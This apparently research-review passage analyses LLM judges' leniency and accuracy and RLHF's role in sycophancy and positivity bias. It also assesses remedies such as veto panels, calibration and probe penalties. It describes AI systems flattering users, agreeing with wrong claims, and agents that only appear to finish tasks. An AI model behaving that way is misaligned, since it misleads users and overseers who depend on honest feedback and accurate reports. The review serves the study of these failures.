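Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in *Beyond Consensus* help show whether judges with a low true negative rate are being generous or missing errors. The model caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, far more than most of the 14 judges, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell valid items from invalid ones from its tendency to say yes. It measures that ability with d′, the difference between the pass rates for valid and invalid items after each rate is converted to a position on the normal curve. For a judge that passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, d′ is 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 83.8% of valid feedback and 46.5% of invalid feedback, d′ is 0.99 − (−0.09), also 1.08. By this measure, Gemini was stricter than the first judge but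 no better at telling good feedback from bad.

A judge with the same ability but no bias toward either answer would correctly label about 70% of the valid feedback and about 70% of the invalid feedback. It would still accept about 30% of the invalid feedback, so limited ability explains part of the problem and a bias toward "valid" explains the rest. That bias doesn't necessarily reflect leniency, because more than 90% of the feedback in the study was valid, and a judge that can't tell the difference will be right more often if it answers "valid".

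Other evidence also suggests that judges can't always recognise failures. About a quarter of the invalid feedback went undetected by all 14 judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish AI agents that had completed a task from agents that only appeared to have done so. On a set of customer-service tasks, no judge's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a real success above a false one, exceeded 0.65, and guessing would score 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a generous judge that recognised the failures could still have scored close to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with the full task specification (0.632) than without it (0.640), so missing information wasn't the problem.

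The examples in a model's prompt can also change how leniently it judges the same work. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer, and varied the four worked examples in its prompt. When three of the four were acceptances, the model accepted 86.0% of one set of answers, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. With balanced examples, or with three rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of theirs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only one set of mostly accepting examples, which also contained a different mix of questions. But a developer who fills a prompt with examples of good answers may well make the judge more lenient.

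### Newer judges

Tests of newer models don't show a consistent bias toward leniency or strictness. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts and found that four were lenient, by between 2.0% (Grok 4.3) and 6.6% (Qwen Plus). The other two lenient judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.4 was slightly strict. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was again close to the experts, passing 66.3% of the work compared with their 67.7%. But the Claude and Gemini judges were strict, and wrongly failed more than three items for every one they wrongly passed.

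*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, was the most lenient of the judges compared on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and among the harshest on another benchmark, MindEval. Differences between judges can have serious consequences. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, a Gemini judge flagged failures in 9.7% of replies to users in crisis, while a Claude judge flagged 30.8%.

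Judges with the same overall accuracy can differ in how often their errors are lenient. In one set of tests in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was correct about 97% of the time with both a basic prompt and a long one, but the share of its errors that were lenient fell from 81.6% with the basic prompt to 50.0% with the long one. About 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient with either prompt. A longer prompt is therefore worth trying, but developers still need to check the results against human labels.

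### Corrections

The simplest remedy is to combine several judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, a majority vote of 14 judges misestimated a model's share of valid feedback by up to 14.8 percentage points. Much of this error came from judges' answers that were missing or in the wrong format, and repairing some of them cut the largest error to 4.8 points. A veto rule, which let any four judges reject a piece of feedback, did better, with a largest error of 2.8 points.

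The veto still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimates were accurate because most of the feedback was valid, so the valid items it rejected roughly balanced the invalid ones it passed. The veto would pass about 93.5% of a model's feedback if 92.5% were valid, but about 82% if only half were valid.

Adding judges also helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate single judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The comparison favours the single judge, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, but it still gives little reason to expect a small panel to help much.

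*Beyond Consensus* also tried regression. All 14 models served as both writers and judges, which gave a 14-by-14 table of pass rates. The regression estimated each writer's true share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates by finding the values that best fit the table. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient verdicts can produce the same table as good feedback. With human labels for five of the writers, the error on a sixth was 1.2 points. This figure is an average over tests on one writer at a time, whereas the veto's 2.8 is a worst case. The method is also labour-intensive, since labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 hours, and it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer.

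A developer who only needs a pass mark can adjust it instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, then calculates the right pass mark on the judge's scale.

For essays, Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each grade should begin on a model's scale. This calibration reduced the best single model's agreement with humans from 0.575 to 0.538 on quadratic weighted kappa. The model gave only whole-number scores, mostly 2, 3 or 4, so there was little to adjust. Averaging the three best models raised agreement to 0.621, and adding essay length raised it to 0.758, about the same as between two humans. The combined method gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that humans had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best model without calibration.

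But length alone reached 0.688, so much of the improvement comes from copying the human preference for long essays. Students who learned this could pad their essays to raise their grades, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter. A stronger model may work better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without calibration, although it scored only 50 essays and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.588 to 0.853.

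## Experiments on what causes the bias and what reduces it

### How RLHF could make models too positive

The usual explanation for sycophancy, and by extension for positivity bias, is that people slightly prefer agreeable replies. During RLHF, the reward model (also called the preference model) learns this preference, and training can make it much stronger.

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the assistant can give either an agreeable reply or a blunt one, the best solution changes the odds of the agreeable reply to

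new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the extra reward for agreeableness and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable reply 55% of the time. The standard way of fitting a reward model then gives Δ = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, an assistant that was agreeable half the time before training would be agreeable about 88% of the time afterwards.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when a learned reward will favour agreement. A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement, so the reward can favour correction even when raters prefer the agreeable reply in most comparisons. For example, if raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 in 90% of comparisons and correction by 99 to 1 in the rest, correction earns the higher reward on average.

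Sharma and colleagues looked for the human preference in 15,000 pairs of replies that crowd-workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. Optimism was one of the 23 features, but the paper's conclusions are about agreement with the user.

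Their evidence on training was mixed. Feedback that followed the user's opinion became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model already gave such feedback at the start, so earlier training probably contributed. When they instead used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two other kinds of sycophancy became rarer, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

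In a 2023 experiment, assistants adjusted their comments on arguments to match the user's opinion. The experiment tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which have all long been superseded. It couldn't show whether the comments were too positive to begin with, because GPT-4 compared each one only with the comment the same assistant gave when the user stated no opinion. One way to measure unearned praise would have been to count the errors missed in those neutral comments, since GPT-3.5 had been told to put a logical error in each of the 300 arguments it wrote for the test.

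A newer analysis weakens the first step of the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to grade how far replies in three sets of human comparisons validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more validating one than the less validating one, in percentage points:

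| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd-workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowd-workers mostly rewarded agreement with users who were right, which is reasonable. Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement most when the user was wrong, so the choice of raters and instructions seems to matter a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these data, and a model might still learn from many examples of justified agreement that agreement is rewarded. Validation also differs from positivity, since a reply can validate users by agreeing with their low opinion of themselves.

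OpenAI described a similar mechanism in a real product after it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it noted that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode fits the RLHF explanation, but OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

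Training can reward agreement even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values they had selected as likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with an LLM judge that applied these rubrics, and other copies with rubrics for the opposite values. Copies trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 pairs. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

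*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of incentive, although the researchers weren't looking for values likely to produce it. They had three open models rank replies according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, then fitted a reward to the rankings. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it.

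### Do reward models favour a positive tone?

A reward model could favour agreement without favouring cheerfulness, so tone needs a separate test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (roughly 128,000 or 256,000 words and word fragments) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher, as they should, and negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

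These reward models therefore don't simply prefer pleasant words. On the "greatest" question, though, eight of the ten distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, while only five showed the opposite pattern on the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which reply is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies. But one-word answers to questions with an obvious tone are limited evidence about feedback on a weak poem, where the right tone is less clear.

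Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested how the tone of full replies affects LLM judges. They took pairs of replies in which people had preferred one, then had a model add emotion to the worse reply and remove it from the better one. They counted how often a judge's correct verdict became wrong. In their illustration, the wrong answer reads "It is wonderful and exciting that 0.11 is greater than 0.9!"

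For seven reward models, the emotional rewriting reversed between 4.7% and 14.9% of correct verdicts. Attractive formatting reversed between 20.4% and 50.2%. Flattery or agreement with the user had a larger effect than emotion in six of the seven models. These figures may overstate the effect of tone, because any rewriting can change a close verdict. Across all kinds of rewriting, one of the two most robust reward models changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right.

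Reward models can also learn preferences that their raters don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features such as wordiness correlated positively with the reward models' choices (0.36) but slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12). An assistant may therefore be cheerful even if people didn't prefer cheerfulness.

### What OptimismBench measures

If post-training causes positivity bias, a post-trained model should be more positive than its base model. Cho and Koshiyama tested 11 such pairs with their skew score, P(success) + P(failure) − 100, but the score is a poor measure of optimism. In their opening example, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call that hopeful, but it scores −15, which counts as pessimistic.

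Average answers from a pilot run with six of the 16 models show how little the score has to do with favouring good outcomes:

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
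| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Five of the six count as optimistic, but three of those five rated failure as more likely than success on average. The last column doesn't measure optimism either, because the 60 scenarios have no known probabilities and perhaps more of them should end in failure.

Cho and Koshiyama also had seven models rate the significance of the opportunities and the risks in ten scenarios. All seven had positive scores, from +16 to +42, which the paper treats as optimism. But a business plan can have both important opportunities and important risks, so the two ratings need not add up to 100.

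The same problem affects the comparison of base and post-trained models:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
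| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that each family's post-training sets the direction of its bias. Post-training clearly changes how the models answer, but it may not change their optimism. The answers from Llama-3.2-1B added up to about 66 before post-training and about 107 after, so the apparent jump in optimism made them more consistent. Across the 11 pairs, post-training moved the score closer to zero in five and further away in six.

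Base models are also hard to question because they are trained only to continue text. Mistral's base model gave a usable answer 10.6% of the time, and the two Llama 3.1 base models did about 60% of the time.

### Gains, losses and answer formats

Marks and Vollberg's comparison of gains and losses does show the direction of a preference. Eight of their nine post-trained models rated gains more intensely than losses, and so did their base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The base model's fitted ratings were about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. The gap remained when they removed unreliable answers, including 191 in which the model had just repeated the sum of money.

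This is only preliminary evidence that post-training isn't the sole cause, since it comes from one base model and the asymmetry appeared in 62% of its simulated participants. None of the nine post-trained models was a version of that base model, so the comparison can't show whether post-training widened the gap. But the result is consistent with the news experiment by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, in which base models' writing expressed less fear and more joy than journalists' writing. Some of the bias may come from the pretraining text.

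The preference for gains largely disappeared when the models had to make choices. Marks and Vollberg offered them a guaranteed sum or a 50:50 gamble and estimated how heavily they weighted losses relative to gains, where 1 means equal weight. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with roughly 2 for people. The models' ratings of how outcomes would feel generally predicted their choices no better than the sums of money did. A model that describes wins very positively may therefore still give realistic advice about a bet.

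The answer format can affect positivity bias as much as the choice of model does. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values and 213 news headlines. When the models rated the statements from 0 to 10, 74.5% of their answers were supportive, compared with 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no.

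The models rated 39.9% of the headlines as positive on a six-point scale, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between two neutral letters, one for positive and one for negative. Forcing a choice therefore made them more negative even without the words "yes" and "no". A separate effect appeared when the question was whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive. The positive share then rose to 59.3%, which matches the tendency to answer "no" that Braun found. Compared with human ratings, the models' ratings were not consistently more positive or more negative on the six-point scale, but they were more negative with the two letters. A judge that seems generous when it gives scores could therefore seem strict when it must pass or fail the same work.

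### Remedies and their effect on accuracy

Harsher feedback can be less accurate. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2 commented on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user said they disliked the argument, Claude 2 replied that sunlight contains no true mix of wavelengths, which is false. When the user said they liked it, Claude 2 praised the argument and got the physics right. Telling an assistant that you hate your draft may well get you more criticism, but it is a poor way to get honest criticism.

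Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They say this removes about a third of the model's 10-point skew, but the skew is based on two answers, so it would drop by 7 points if both fell by 3.5. The model may also have lowered its estimates simply because the warning implied that they were too high. Without known probabilities, nobody can tell whether the new estimates were more accurate.

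Removing information about the user has clearer benefits. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. People who want a frank opinion from an assistant with a memory might do better to turn the memory off. However, this measure doesn't count the opposite mistake of challenging a user who is right.

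Developers can also change the reward. Sharma and colleagues did so without retraining, by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's preference model scored. They tested this on 266 misconceptions, using the preference model to choose among 4,096 replies from a model prompted to agree with the user. The added request made the chosen replies more accurate, at least on factual claims. Without it, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply to the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

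Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a penalty into the reward itself. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to give each reply a sycophancy score *S*. They then replaced the original reward *R* with

R − λS,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. To test it, they had OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the one with the highest reward. With the original reward, choosing from more comments widened the gap between feedback on poems the user liked and feedback on poems the user disliked. With the penalty, the gap narrowed.

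A smaller gap shows that the user's opinion mattered less, but not that the feedback became fairer, since an assistant that called all 300 poems excellent would have no gap. Probes may also fail on other biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a linear probe can't remove reward models' preference for familiar writing styles, because style is too entangled with content.

Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them, each with its own weight, as the reward in their experiments. To score sycophancy, a grader compares a reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Penalising sycophancy this way substantially reduced how far the trained models' answers followed users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. The score again measures independence from the user, not accuracy. The rubric also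 has separate items for excessively soft and excessively harsh feedback, so a developer can penalise both.

Researchers who retrain a judge can check its accuracy more easily, because they know in advance which reply is better. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse reply had a misleading feature, such as an emotional tone or attractive formatting. This reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' ability to choose the better reply. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports a smaller gain from a similar method, which reduced the average miscalibration between reward models' preferences and human ones by 6.9%.
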